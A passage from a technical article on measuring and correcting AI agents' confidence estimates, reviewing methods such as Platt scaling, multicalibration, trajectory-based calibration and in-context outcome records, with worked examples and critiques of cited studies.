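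With shrinkage, however, the estimate falls slowly when the agent really is much worse at one task type than at the rest. If the true success rate on migrations is 25%, the estimate will average 57% after four outcomes, 40% after 20 and 29% after 100. If migrations are already known to be harder than the agent's other work, it is better to centre the prior on a lower rate, such as the agent's rate on other risky database tasks.

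The same idea can stabilize histogram binning. Guo and colleagues describe a method that places a beta prior on the success rate in each bin and averages over many ways of drawing the bins. One could also centre each bin's prior on the confidence that the log-odds shift gives. For the five migrations at 90%, a prior worth 10 outcomes at 79% would correct the confidence to 86%, compared with 100% under plain binning. Tasks that belong to several types need further methods, as do agents whose old outcomes no longer reflect how they work.

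### What a formula cannot do

A strictly increasing correction keeps tasks in the same order of confidence, so AUROC within the task type doesn't change. The shift, temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are all strictly increasing. Histogram binning and isotonic regression can change AUROC by creating ties. For example, if a bin combined the migrations at 50% and 70%, AUROC on the record of 20 would fall from 0.80 to 0.75.

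The coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues shows that confidence estimates can be well calibrated but barely distinguish successes from failures. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates from ordinary reviews of its finished work had an ECE of 42 points. Prompting it to look for bugs reduced the ECE to 30 points, while applying Platt scaling to the ordinary-review estimates reduced it to 1 point. But the estimates from both kinds of review ranked the tasks little better than guessing.

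The ECE would almost certainly be higher than 1 point on new tasks. The paper describes no held-out tasks or cross-fitting for this test, so Kaddour and colleagues probably fitted and scored the curve on the same 100 tasks. Platt scaling makes the mean corrected confidence match the success rate on the tasks used for fitting. Since the agent's estimates hardly separated successes from failures, the curve must be nearly flat, with most corrected estimates close to the success rate of 35%. Together, these nearly guarantee an ECE close to zero on those tasks. On 100 new tasks, chance alone would produce an average error of about 5 points, counting the uncertainty in both the old and the new success rates.

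Their conclusion still holds, because 5 points is far below 30. Even without a curve, stating 35% on every task would give a better Brier score (0.23) than the bug hunt (0.31) or the ordinary reviews (0.40). But a user would mostly learn from the corrected number how often this agent succeeds on such tasks, and very little about whether a particular change works.

Better discrimination within a type requires another input. Kaddour and colleagues combined the estimates from before and after the work. For GPT-5.2-Codex, taking the higher of the two gave an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.62 and 0.58 for the separate estimates, though with 100 tasks the improvement could be luck. The other two models showed almost no gain.

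The results of Platt scaling also depend on which confidence signal it adjusts. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, tested 14 models on repairing bugs, fixing security flaws and responding to reviewers' comments. Platt scaling worked better with the lowest token probability in a change than with the average over all tokens. One wrong token can break a program, and averaging can hide its low probability among the routine tokens that make up most of a change.

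### Adding signals from the whole run

*Holistic Trajectory Calibration*, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends this approach to an agent's entire run. It is essentially Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one:

logit(corrected) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b

Each x is a feature of the run, and each w is a weight learned from past outcomes. All the features are computed from the number of tokens in each step and the probabilities the model assigned to those tokens.

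| Family | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Average change in confidence between steps; largest single drop |
| Position | 14 | Average confidence in the first step and in the last |
| Stability | 10 | How unevenly confidence is spread over the tokens within a step |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps; average number of tokens per step |

Four of the features repeat others under different names, so only 44 are distinct. That is still a lot for a short record, so Zhang and colleagues shrink the weights toward zero. One version of the model keeps all the features. The *sparse* version sets many weights to exactly zero, and it kept between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark.

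The evaluation used eight benchmarks, with 500 runs from each of six, 448 from the science test GPQA, and 165 from GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Scores come from five-fold cross-fitting. The table compares the sparse model with the agent's stated confidence and with the average token probability in the last step, after temperature scaling. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

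| Benchmark | Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Stated | 12.1 points | 0.196 | 0.66 |
| | Last step, temperature-scaled | 7.1 points | 0.178 | 0.70 |
| | Sparse model | 6.8 points | 0.140 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | Stated | 45.4 points | 0.523 | 0.59 |
| | Last step, temperature-scaled | 13.9 points | 0.258 | 0.61 |
| | Sparse model | 10.2 points | 0.213 | 0.71 |
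| Humanity's Last Exam | Stated | 65.6 points | 0.531 | 0.61 |
| | Last step, temperature-scaled | 43.6 points | 0.278 | 0.63 |
| | Sparse model | 3.1 points | 0.090 | 0.64 |

The largest improvement was on Humanity's Last Exam, but it is the weakest evidence that the features help. The scores imply that the agent answered only about 10% of these questions correctly. Temperature scaling cannot lower a confidence from above 50% to below it, so it was bound to leave an error of about 40 points. Any formula that adds a constant shift could have removed most of that error. Stating 10% confidence on every question would have given a Brier score of about 0.09, the same as the sparse model's. In one example from the paper, the agent gave a wrong answer about the tuning of a German folk song, and the method cut its confidence from 97% to 5%, but a calibrated method would give low confidence to almost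 every answer on a test this hard.

The results on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence that the features help. AUROC rose by 0.05 on SimpleQA and by 0.10 on GPQA, which no increasing formula applied to the old confidence could achieve. Averaging the token probabilities over the whole run achieves part of the GPQA gain more simply, with an AUROC of 0.65. The first and last steps mattered most on GPQA, while the weights were spread more evenly across the feature families on SimpleQA.

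The simple model suits tasks with few recorded outcomes. When trained on 100 to 400 SimpleQA runs, it had lower errors than neural networks that read the raw sequence of token probabilities, and its errors varied much less. Zhang and colleagues also compared feature families on 3,446 runs pooled from seven benchmarks. All 48 features together gave an AUROC of 0.84, and the five structural features alone gave 0.78. The pooled AUROC is higher than the AUROC on any single benchmark, so some of it probably comes from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones.

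Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on one benchmark and applied it to another without retraining. These are results for the sparse version:

| Trained on | Applied to | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on the target | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA (questions that combine several documents) | 7.0 points | 8.2 points | 0.73 | 0.73 |
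| SimpleQA | GPQA | 30.4 points | 10.2 points | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 2.8 points | 5.5 points | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 8.1 points | 4.8 points | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 50.4 points | 3.1 points | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the transferred model ranked the runs as well as a model trained on the target, but its confidence was off by 50 points. The signs of a failing run that it had learned carried over to the target, but the overall success rate did not. This suggests learning the weights from a large mixed record, then fitting a log-odds shift to the outcomes on each task type, which takes far fewer outcomes than learning the weights. Zhang and colleagues leave such fine-tuning for specific tasks to future work.

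The paper also tests a general version, trained on seven benchmarks, on GAIA. Its ECE was 11.8 points, better than the 14.2 points of a model trained on GAIA itself, and the paper presents this as a step toward a universal calibrator. But the general version had a worse AUROC (0.65 against 0.69) and a worse Brier score (0.245 against 0.233). Stating 50% on every task would give a Brier score of 0.25, so the general version added very little on the benchmark that most resembles an agent's real work.

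The method also needs token probabilities and a finished run. It can help decide whether to accept an agent's work, but not whether to assign the task. Zhang and colleagues suggest training versions of it on partial runs, which could warn of failure before the agent finishes.

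## How should tasks be grouped into types?

A broad task type can hide errors in opposite directions, and a narrow one may have too few outcomes to correct. Suppose the record also notes the size of the database in each of the agent's 100 migrations, and whether it ran on PostgreSQL or MySQL, two common database systems. The agent stated 70% every time, and these are its successes:

| | Small databases | Large databases | Both sizes |
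|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 27 of 30 (90%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| MySQL | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Both systems | 39 of 50 (78%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Treating all migrations as one type would lower every 70% estimate to 50%. This would be right on average, but the agent would be underconfident by 28 points on small databases and overconfident by 28 points on large ones. Splitting by both size and system removes these errors but leaves only 20 or 30 outcomes per type. The 95% interval for the success rate of small MySQL migrations runs from 39% to 78%, compared with 40% to 60% for all migrations. Every further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of types, so ten attributes would give 1,024 types, most of them empty.

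Whether a split helps depends on how much the success rates differ. If one divides a type into equal halves, a shared estimate is wrong by half the difference on each of them. Separate estimates avoid that error, but each has twice the variance because it uses half as many outcomes. When the overall success rate is 50%, splitting reduces the expected squared error only if the true rates of the two halves differ by more than

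1/√(N + 1)

where N is the number of outcomes before the split. That is 10 points for 100 migrations and 22 points for 20. Shrinkage makes the choice less stark, since a narrow type with few outcomes then stays close to the broad one.

The formula refers to true differences, but observed differences can mislead anyone who searches for the best split. If someone tries 20 meaningless attributes, each dividing the 100 migrations in half, the largest observed difference will usually be about 20 points. It is safer to choose the attributes in advance, or to test a promising split on later outcomes. One candidate attribute is the set of tools an agent uses. Xuan and colleagues found that search and code execution affected confidence differently, and they conclude that tool-using agents need calibration strategies specific to each domain.

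### Overlapping types and multicalibration

Task types can overlap. The outcome of a large PostgreSQL migration, for example, counts toward both the group of PostgreSQL migrations and the group of large migrations. *Multicalibration* extends calibration within types to overlapping groups by requiring the agent to be calibrated within every group on a list at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to protect groups of people from discriminatory predictions.

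With limited data, we can only require this approximately. Detommaso and colleagues require the average squared gap within each group, multiplied by the group's share of all tasks, to stay below a tolerance α. This is a weak constraint for rare groups. If α is 0.01, the typical gap can reach 14 percentage points in a group that makes up half the tasks, and 45 points in one that makes up 5%.

The standard algorithm repeats three steps:

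1. For each group and confidence level, multiply the share of tasks there by the squared gap between confidence and success rate.
2. Take the combination with the largest result and change the confidence on those tasks to their success rate.
3. Recalculate everything, and stop when no result exceeds the tolerance.

For the 100 migrations, the list might contain four groups: PostgreSQL, MySQL, small and large. With a tolerance of 0.005, the algorithm makes two changes:

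| Round | Group and current confidence | Tasks | Success rate | Share × squared gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large, at 70% | 50 | 22% | 0.115 | 70% becomes 22% |
| 2 | PostgreSQL, at 70% | 30 | 90% | 0.012 | 70% becomes 90% |
| 3 | MySQL, at 22% | 20 | 10% | 0.003 | None, below tolerance |

By the second round, only small PostgreSQL migrations are still at 70%, so the algorithm corrects them separately, although that combination was not on the list. Small MySQL migrations stay at 70%, 10 points too high, because there are only 20 of them.

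Each change lowers the Brier score on the record by exactly the number in the fifth column. Here the score falls from 0.29 to 0.16, while setting every confidence to 50% would give 0.25. Since a Brier score can't go below zero, the algorithm must eventually stop. Detommaso and colleagues describe a version that rounds confidence to a grid and needs fewer than 4/α² iterations.

The improvement on new tasks will be smaller, because later rounds often adjust confidence on just a few tasks. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this overfitting by letting a round adjust confidence on all of a group's tasks above or below some confidence level, so the adjustment is based on more outcomes. Their version also stops when the next adjustment would affect too few tasks, or when the Brier score on held-out data no longer improves.

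*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) describes how much data multicalibration needs in theory. For a finite list of groups, the number of outcomes that suffices grows roughly as

(1/error)³ × log(number of groups)

Halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many outcomes, but going from 10 groups to 100 takes only twice as many.

For a short record, a simpler method is to fit one log-odds shift per attribute and add them up. Fitted to the migrations, this gives

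logit(corrected) = logit(stated) + 1.23 − 2.87 (if large) − 1.60 (if MySQL)

The corrected confidences are 89% and 31% for small and large PostgreSQL migrations, and 62% and 8% for MySQL, all within 2 points of the observed rates. With ten yes-or-no attributes, the method would need 11 numbers instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations. It makes average confidence match the success rate within each group, but it doesn't guarantee a match at every confidence level. It also assumes that a large database reduces the odds of success by the same factor on both systems.

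### Groups based on questions and reasoning

Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models in 2024. They formed groups in two ways, since the questions weren't already grouped. They converted each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and clustered questions with similar embeddings. They also asked a language model yes-or-no questions about each question, such as whether it involves mathematics or is ambiguous, and grouped the questions by the answers.

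They tested four small models, now long outdated, on six sets of questions. These are the average Brier scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, with groups from clustering:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.305 |
| Basic multicalibration algorithm | 0.252 |
| One log-odds curve for all questions | 0.228 |
| Multicalibration with protection against overfitting | 0.225 |
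| One log-odds shift per group | 0.224 |

Most of the improvement came from correcting confidence at all, and grouping added little. The basic multicalibration algorithm did worse than a single curve on all six question sets. Even with protection against overfitting, it only tied with the single curve on two of them.

Groups help more when they provide information that a question's topic does not. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) added groups based on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A second language model checked, for example, whether this reasoning expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim.

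One of their examples covers computer-security questions on which the model's confidence was 70–80% after multicalibration by topic. Average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the model seemed well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% on questions where its reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% on the other 53. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups, so overconfidence in the first and underconfidence in the second had cancelled out.

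Fedorova and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B with four sets of questions. These are the Brier scores on held-out questions:

| Groups | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one correction for all) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

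Adding reasoning groups to topics lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0%. On three of the four sets, reasoning groups alone did better than topics alone, and adding topics to them made almost no difference. The exception was PopQA, which has short factual questions. On the other three, the model's errors were evidently easier to predict from how it reached an answer than from the subject.

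Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding a group can reduce the error only if it exposes mistakes that the existing groups do not. Even then, it can make the final result worse, because the algorithm always takes the largest immediate improvement and may merge tasks that it should have kept apart.

Tasks might be grouped by whether the agent ran the tests or abandoned its first plan. These facts are known only after the work, so such groups can correct only the confidence the agent states afterward.

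### Discovering types that nobody has named

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for groups without a list of topics or attributes. They define a *miscalibration field*, which gives the expected error at each possible input x:

δ(x) = E[outcome − confidence | input = x]

A negative value means overconfidence, the reverse of the sign used for the overconfidence gap. A single outcome is a poor estimate of this expected error. If confidence is 70%, the observed error is either +30 or −70 points, even when 70% is exactly right. The method therefore averages errors over similar inputs, giving closer ones more weight.

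Deciding which inputs are similar is difficult because a model may be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another about the same subject. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small neural network to map the language model's internal representation of each question to a point in a new space. Training favours arrangements in which the average error among neighbouring questions is far from zero. If overconfident and underconfident cases lie close together, their errors cancel, so the network learns to move them apart.

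The network could score well in training without finding real groups, by placing every question far from all the others. Each average would then contain a single error, which is always large and mostly noise. To prevent this, training penalized any neighbourhood whose weights added up to less than 20, where a question at the same point counts as 1 and a distant one as almost 0. Training used batches of 1,024 questions, so a neighbourhood needed about 2% of a batch to avoid the penalty. With the same minimum, an agent's record of 100 outcomes could be divided into only about five separate regions.

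The estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one in a test with 10,000 artificial data points in three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then studied 12 language models on four datasets, for a total of 48 model-dataset pairs. For each pair, they marked the regions where the estimated error exceeded 5 points in either direction and measured calibration there on held-out questions.

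In 18 of the 48 pairs, calibration error was at least 0.06 higher in the worse region than over all questions. These regions held 41% of the test questions on average. In the other 30 pairs, the difference was smaller, and some models were overconfident almost everywhere. In several model families, larger models had more uneven errors.

The field can also correct the model's confidence, raising it where the model is underconfident and lowering it where the model is overconfident. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling, which use only the confidence number, improved overall calibration. Within the discovered regions, their results were less consistent, and they often made calibration worse where it had been good. The local correction reduced the error in both underconfident and overconfident regions without making calibration worse elsewhere. Its advantage over isotonic regression was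 largest where errors varied most between inputs.

This comparison favours the local method somewhat, since the same field defined the regions and supplied the correction. The experiments also used base models, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models answered multiple-choice questions or chose the better of two responses, and their confidence came from token probabilities. None worked as an agent. The datasets had about 12,000 to 193,000 examples. The method also needs the model's internal representation, which customers of a commercial model can't see.

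A simpler way to discover types is to cluster the tasks and fit a separate curve to each cluster. Lin and colleagues did this for code repair, clustering by the model's confidence and embeddings of the code. Each new code change gets the Platt curve of the nearest cluster. If it resembles no cluster, it gets the general curve or keeps its original confidence. Separate curves worked better than a single one, most clearly for responding to reviewers' comments and less so for fixing bugs and security flaws. They had between 1,600 and 2,000 examples per task for fitting, far fewer than Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had but more than most agents have in their records.

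### Predicting success from difficulty and ability

One can also do without types and estimate how hard each task is. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapt *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that places students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions on one scale. An agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Each contributes to the agent's ability:

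logit(P(success)) = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

If the two abilities add up to 1, the agent has a 73% chance of succeeding on a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

The abilities and difficulties come from public results that show which agents solved which tasks. For a task that no agent has attempted, Ge and colleagues predict the difficulty from its features. A language model rates the task on 15 scales, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs, and a regression converts the ratings into a difficulty. This table shows AUROC on new tasks from four coding benchmarks:

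| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate only | Ratings from the task description | Ratings from description, code, tests and solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

In real work there is no reference solution to rate before the agent starts, so the achievable results probably lie between the last two columns. Each AUROC is also calculated over many agents. The predictions behind the first column are the same for every task a given agent attempts, so their AUROC would be 0.50 for any single agent. The values in that column are higher only because the predictions separate strong agents from weak ones, which also raises the values in the other columns.

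The method mainly appeals for agents with short records because it can use other agents' results. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues used such results to predict the ability of new combinations of model and scaffold. The predictions were about as accurate as estimates from ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the agent's own results mattered more than the starting estimate. The method can't make these predictions for a model or scaffold that is missing from the data.

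Predictions for an entirely new benchmark were much weaker. The best AUROC was 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, while difficulties estimated from actual results on those benchmarks gave 0.91.

Ge and colleagues measured ranking, not calibration, so the predicted probabilities may still need correcting. A single ability score also can't describe an agent that is unusually good at writing tests but bad at migrations. Both problems could be handled by using the predicted log-odds as an input to the correction formula, alongside the agent's stated confidence and a shift for each task type.

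### When is one correction enough?

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on ordinary classifiers, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset. On tabular data such as income or credit records, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated within the groups too, and multicalibration did not significantly improve simple neural networks.

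Multicalibration helped more on images and text, where the better of the two algorithms tested reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases. But applying one correction to all the data sometimes worked better. For a model that detects toxic comments, the worst group's error was 0.060 without correction, 0.043 with multicalibration and 0.032 with one isotonic regression for all comments. Both multicalibration algorithms also needed careful tuning and a lot of data.

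Results from Meta are more favourable. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes a list of features instead of a list of groups. It builds decision trees that use these features and the current prediction to find where the predictions are wrong, corrects them, and repeats until the error on held-out data stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the predictions unchanged. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models, and Meta now uses it on hundreds.

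The two studies used different data and methods, and neither included agents. Meta's systems make more than a million corrected predictions per second, so a shortage of outcomes is unlikely to be their main problem. An agent's record is more like the small datasets on which a single formula performed competitively. A single formula can still worsen calibration if errors differ enough between types, as when Khan and Misri's shared temperature more than doubled the pooled calibration error.

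A simple check is to apply one correction to the whole record and see whether the remaining gaps are larger than chance would produce. For each type, we subtract the expected number of successes from the actual number, divide by the standard deviation and square the result. If one correction suits all the types, the squares should add up to about the number of types minus one. After correcting every migration to 50%, the four combinations of size and system give 19.2, 4.8, 0.8 and 12.8, a total of 37.6. Chance would produce a total above 7.8 only 5% of the time, so these migrations need more than one correction. But with only five outcomes per type, the check would usually miss differences of 20 points.

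## Can a model learn from a record placed in its context?

A language model's weights stay fixed while it works, but its context affects what it writes next. Someone can therefore put the agent's past tasks, stated confidences and outcomes in the prompt before asking for its next estimate. For the database migrations, the prompt might contain the full text of earlier runs, a few similar runs fetched from a memory store, or just the success rate.

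A model with the record in its context can judge which past tasks resemble the new one, which a simple formula can't do. It can change its behaviour as well as its estimate, for example by declining a migration. But it may ignore the record or overreact to it, whereas a formula always applies the correction.

### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues offered models paid coding jobs, which test this kind of learning from outcomes. The jobs were short Python exercises, 271 that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They came in series of nine, and each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable jobs was used once, filled with randomly chosen exercises. Half the jobs at every position were therefore solvable, so a model that accepted everything or declined everything would break even on average.

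For each job, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A success earned a dollar and a failure cost a dollar. The model then saw the result and its profit so far, and all of this stayed in its context. If it declined, it never learned whether it would have succeeded. The prompt also said that accepting a job and failing was a sign of overconfidence, so the model didn't have to infer this itself.

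The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned the most, and their profits rose substantially. GPT-4.1's average confidence hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. General ability did not guarantee learning, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. At the ninth job, every model's average confidence was still above 50%.

Some remaining overconfidence is reasonable after so few outcomes. Suppose a model starts with a 70% estimate that should count as much as 10 outcomes, then sees 4 successes in 8 jobs. By the shrinkage formula, it should state (7 + 4)/(10 + 8), or 61%. GPT-4.1 barely responded over nine jobs, though that is too few to show whether a model would eventually reach 50%.

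Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the jobs by the fifth one, as a perfect forecaster would. Its AUROC did not improve. Its profit rose because it began to use the discrimination it already had. The expected profit per job is

½ × (share of solvable jobs accepted − share of unsolvable jobs accepted)

The table shows how much this can matter for a hypothetical model with an AUROC of 0.70, assuming its confidence follows bell curves of equal width on solvable and unsolvable jobs.

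| Jobs accepted | Solvable jobs accepted | Unsolvable jobs accepted | Expected profit per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 84% | $0.06 |
| 50% | 64% | 36% | $0.14 |

If the model in the first row instead refused jobs at random until it reached 50%, its profit would fall to about $0.03.

For many of the larger models, acceptance fell much more than stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues explain this by risk aversion. They grouped each model's decisions by its profit so far and looked for the confidence threshold that best separated acceptances from refusals. The threshold shows how a model weighs gains against losses, because at that confidence it should be indifferent between accepting and declining. A threshold of 70% would mean that losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as gaining one. If such a model lowered its confidence from 75% to 65%, it would switch from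 accepting to declining, but it would still be overconfident if its true chance of success was 50%.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. All the jobs were Python exercises, so the experiment tested whether a model becomes more cautious in general, not whether it can learn that it is good at one type of task and bad at another.

### Fifty scored questions

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, give a model a longer record of scored forecasts. The model first plays 50 rounds of a *credence game*, in which it answers a four-option question about a common misconception and states a confidence between 25% and 99%. For a confidence of c, the score is

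30 × log₂(4c) if the answer is right

30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3) if it is wrong

The scores for right and wrong answers are both zero at 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly. An answer given with 90% confidence scores +55 if right and −87 if wrong, and one given with 99% confidence scores +60 or −187. This is a proper scoring rule. If the true chance of being right is q and the stated confidence is c, the expected score peaks where q/c = (1 − q)/(1 − c), which means c = q. A model that is right 65% of the time would average +15 by stating 65%, +6 by stating 90% and −27 by stating 99%.

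The results of all 50 rounds then go into the prompt before each test question. Each round lists the model's answer, the correct answer, the confidence and the score, followed by running averages and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." The example in the paper omits the questions, so a model could learn from such a record that its confidence is generally too high, but not on which topics.

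Fang and colleagues tested four models, the largest open one having 27 billion parameters, on academic questions, trivia and school mathematics. Their method also asks the model to reason step by step before answering. Together, the record and the reasoning reduced average ECE by 58%. Testing them separately shows that most of this came from the reasoning:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
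|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63.5% | 31.1 points | 0.318 | 0.64 |
| With the record | 62.6% | 27.9 points | 0.288 | 0.66 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 16.6 points | 0.176 | 0.69 |
| With both | 77.4% | 13.0 points | 0.166 | 0.68 |

Reasoning alone accounted for 14.5 of the 18.1 points of improvement, largely because the models got more answers right. Llama 3.1 8B solved 13% of mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately and 85% when it could reason first, and its ECE fell from 83 points to 13. As with the scores on Humanity's Last Exam, higher accuracy alone can reduce the calibration error of a model that is nearly certain of every answer.

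The record lowered ECE by 3.2 points without reasoning and by 3.6 points with it. This effect is small but consistent, appearing in 23 of 24 comparisons across the four models and three question sets, with and without reasoning. The record didn't improve average accuracy, and when the models reasoned first, average AUROC fell slightly. The record seems to have worked mainly by lowering confidence in general.

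A longer record was not clearly better. Ten rounds worked about as well as 50, and with 100 rounds Llama's error on the academic questions rose from 33 to 38 points. The scoring rule made little difference either. In one test, a right answer earned c − ¼ and a wrong answer lost the same amount. Fang and colleagues call this rule proper, but it isn't. The expected score is

(2q − 1)(c − ¼)

so a model that is right 70% of the time would do best by always stating 99%. Replacing the logarithmic rule with this one changed average ECE by only about 1 point. The models were probably responding to the list of results and the verdicts of overconfidence, which don't depend on the scoring rule.

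The paper doesn't compare the record with a recalibration formula, on the grounds that formulas require questions with known answers, but the game uses 50 such questions. Fitting a log-odds shift to the same 50 results would show whether the model's use of the record improves calibration more than a one-number formula does.

### What feedback does for people

People similarly learn quickly from feedback on their confidence but carry only some of the improvement over to other tasks. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave volunteers 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements each. After every session, the volunteers spent five to ten minutes discussing a graph of their calibration with the researchers. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

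Later tests suggest that the volunteers had learned to lower their stated probabilities rather than to judge difficulty better. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), the same researchers gave 500 general-knowledge questions to 15 of the volunteers three to twelve months after their training. They compared the results with those of 12 untrained people and eight experts, most of whom had researched overconfidence.

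| Group | Overconfidence gap | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +6 points | 0.37 |
| Trained | −3 points | 0.30 |
| Experts | −7 points | 0.60 |

Sensitivity is the difference in mean confidence between easy and hard questions, divided by the difference in accuracy. It corresponds to r in the earlier formula for hard and easy tasks, where 1 is perfect. The trained group did no better on sensitivity than the untrained group and still showed the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff point out that the trained group's good overall calibration may have been luck, because the test was about as hard as the training questions. An agent that learned from a record of hard migrations could likewise become underconfident on easy ones.

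The experts had apparently overcorrected for a bias they knew well. Prompts that warn a model about overconfidence could make it overcorrect too. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suggest in *Categorical Confidence* that the few methods that had worked on people were directive, so they may simply have shown people how to change the numbers they gave.

People need information about the task to improve their discrimination. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) asked 84 students to judge from slides which of two periods a work of art came from. A few minutes of personal feedback on calibration lowered overconfidence on hard slides from 19 to 11 points but did not improve discrimination. A half-hour lecture on art history raised accuracy on hard slides from 57% to 71% and improved discrimination, but overconfidence on easy slides rose from 4 to 11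 points. By analogy, an agent's success rate on migrations might correct its average confidence, but it would need to know why earlier migrations failed in order to tell risky ones from safe ones.

A general lesson about overconfidence can do harm where it doesn't apply. Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. The analysts had been overconfident when estimating ranges for unknown quantities, and the course improved their calibration. On true-or-false questions, they had been underconfident, and the course made them more so. Training does sometimes transfer well. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports that less than 30 minutes of general training modestly reduced students' overconfidence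 in football forecasts. But the analysts' results are a good reason to keep an agent's record separate for each task type.

### Retrieving similar cases

A memory store can supply details that a success rate leaves out. In *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second model, the *critic*, uses such a store to estimate the chance that an agent's next action will advance its task. After the run, a language model labels each action as productive or unproductive. The store keeps that label with the task, the situation, the action, its result and the critic's original confidence.

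When the agent proposes a new action, the system finds stored cases with similar wording. It places the closest productive and unproductive cases in the critic's context, in equal numbers where possible. The store starts empty and grows after each run, while the critic's weights stay fixed. These are the results with GPT-5.4 as the critic, compared with asking the same model to reason step by step before giving its confidence:

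| Benchmark | ECE, reasoning | ECE, memory store | AUROC, reasoning | AUROC, memory store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (recorded web tasks) | 45.9 points | 17.6 points | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Mind2Web-Live (live web tasks) | 41.2 points | 17.1 points | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| AMEX (phone apps) | 19.9 points | 18.3 points | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| InterCode-Bash (typed commands) | 33.9 points | 25.4 points | 0.52 | 0.64 |

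Discrimination improved on all four benchmarks, most clearly on live web tasks, probably because the critic receives different cases for each action, chosen for their similarity to it. In the credence game, the same 50 rounds precede every question, so they can't be used to distinguish one question from another. Some of the gain may instead come from a warning the critic receives when an action repeats a recent one.

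Errors of 17 to 25 points are still large, and the way the system selects cases may contribute to them. Even if only one in ten similar actions had worked, the critic would be given as many successes as failures, so the examples would not show how rare success is. Adding the actual success rate to the prompt would show this, as long as the stored cases were recent enough to reflect how the agent works now.

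### Showing an agent its success rates

No published experiment seems to have shown an agent its own success rates by task type and then measured its confidence on new tasks. The closest is *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can estimate such rates. Eighteen models answered questions from 20 academic subjects in 50-question sessions. A simulated user commented on the answers, but some comments were wrong and others gave no clear judgement. Each model then estimated its accuracy in each subject, once with the session's history in its context and once without it.

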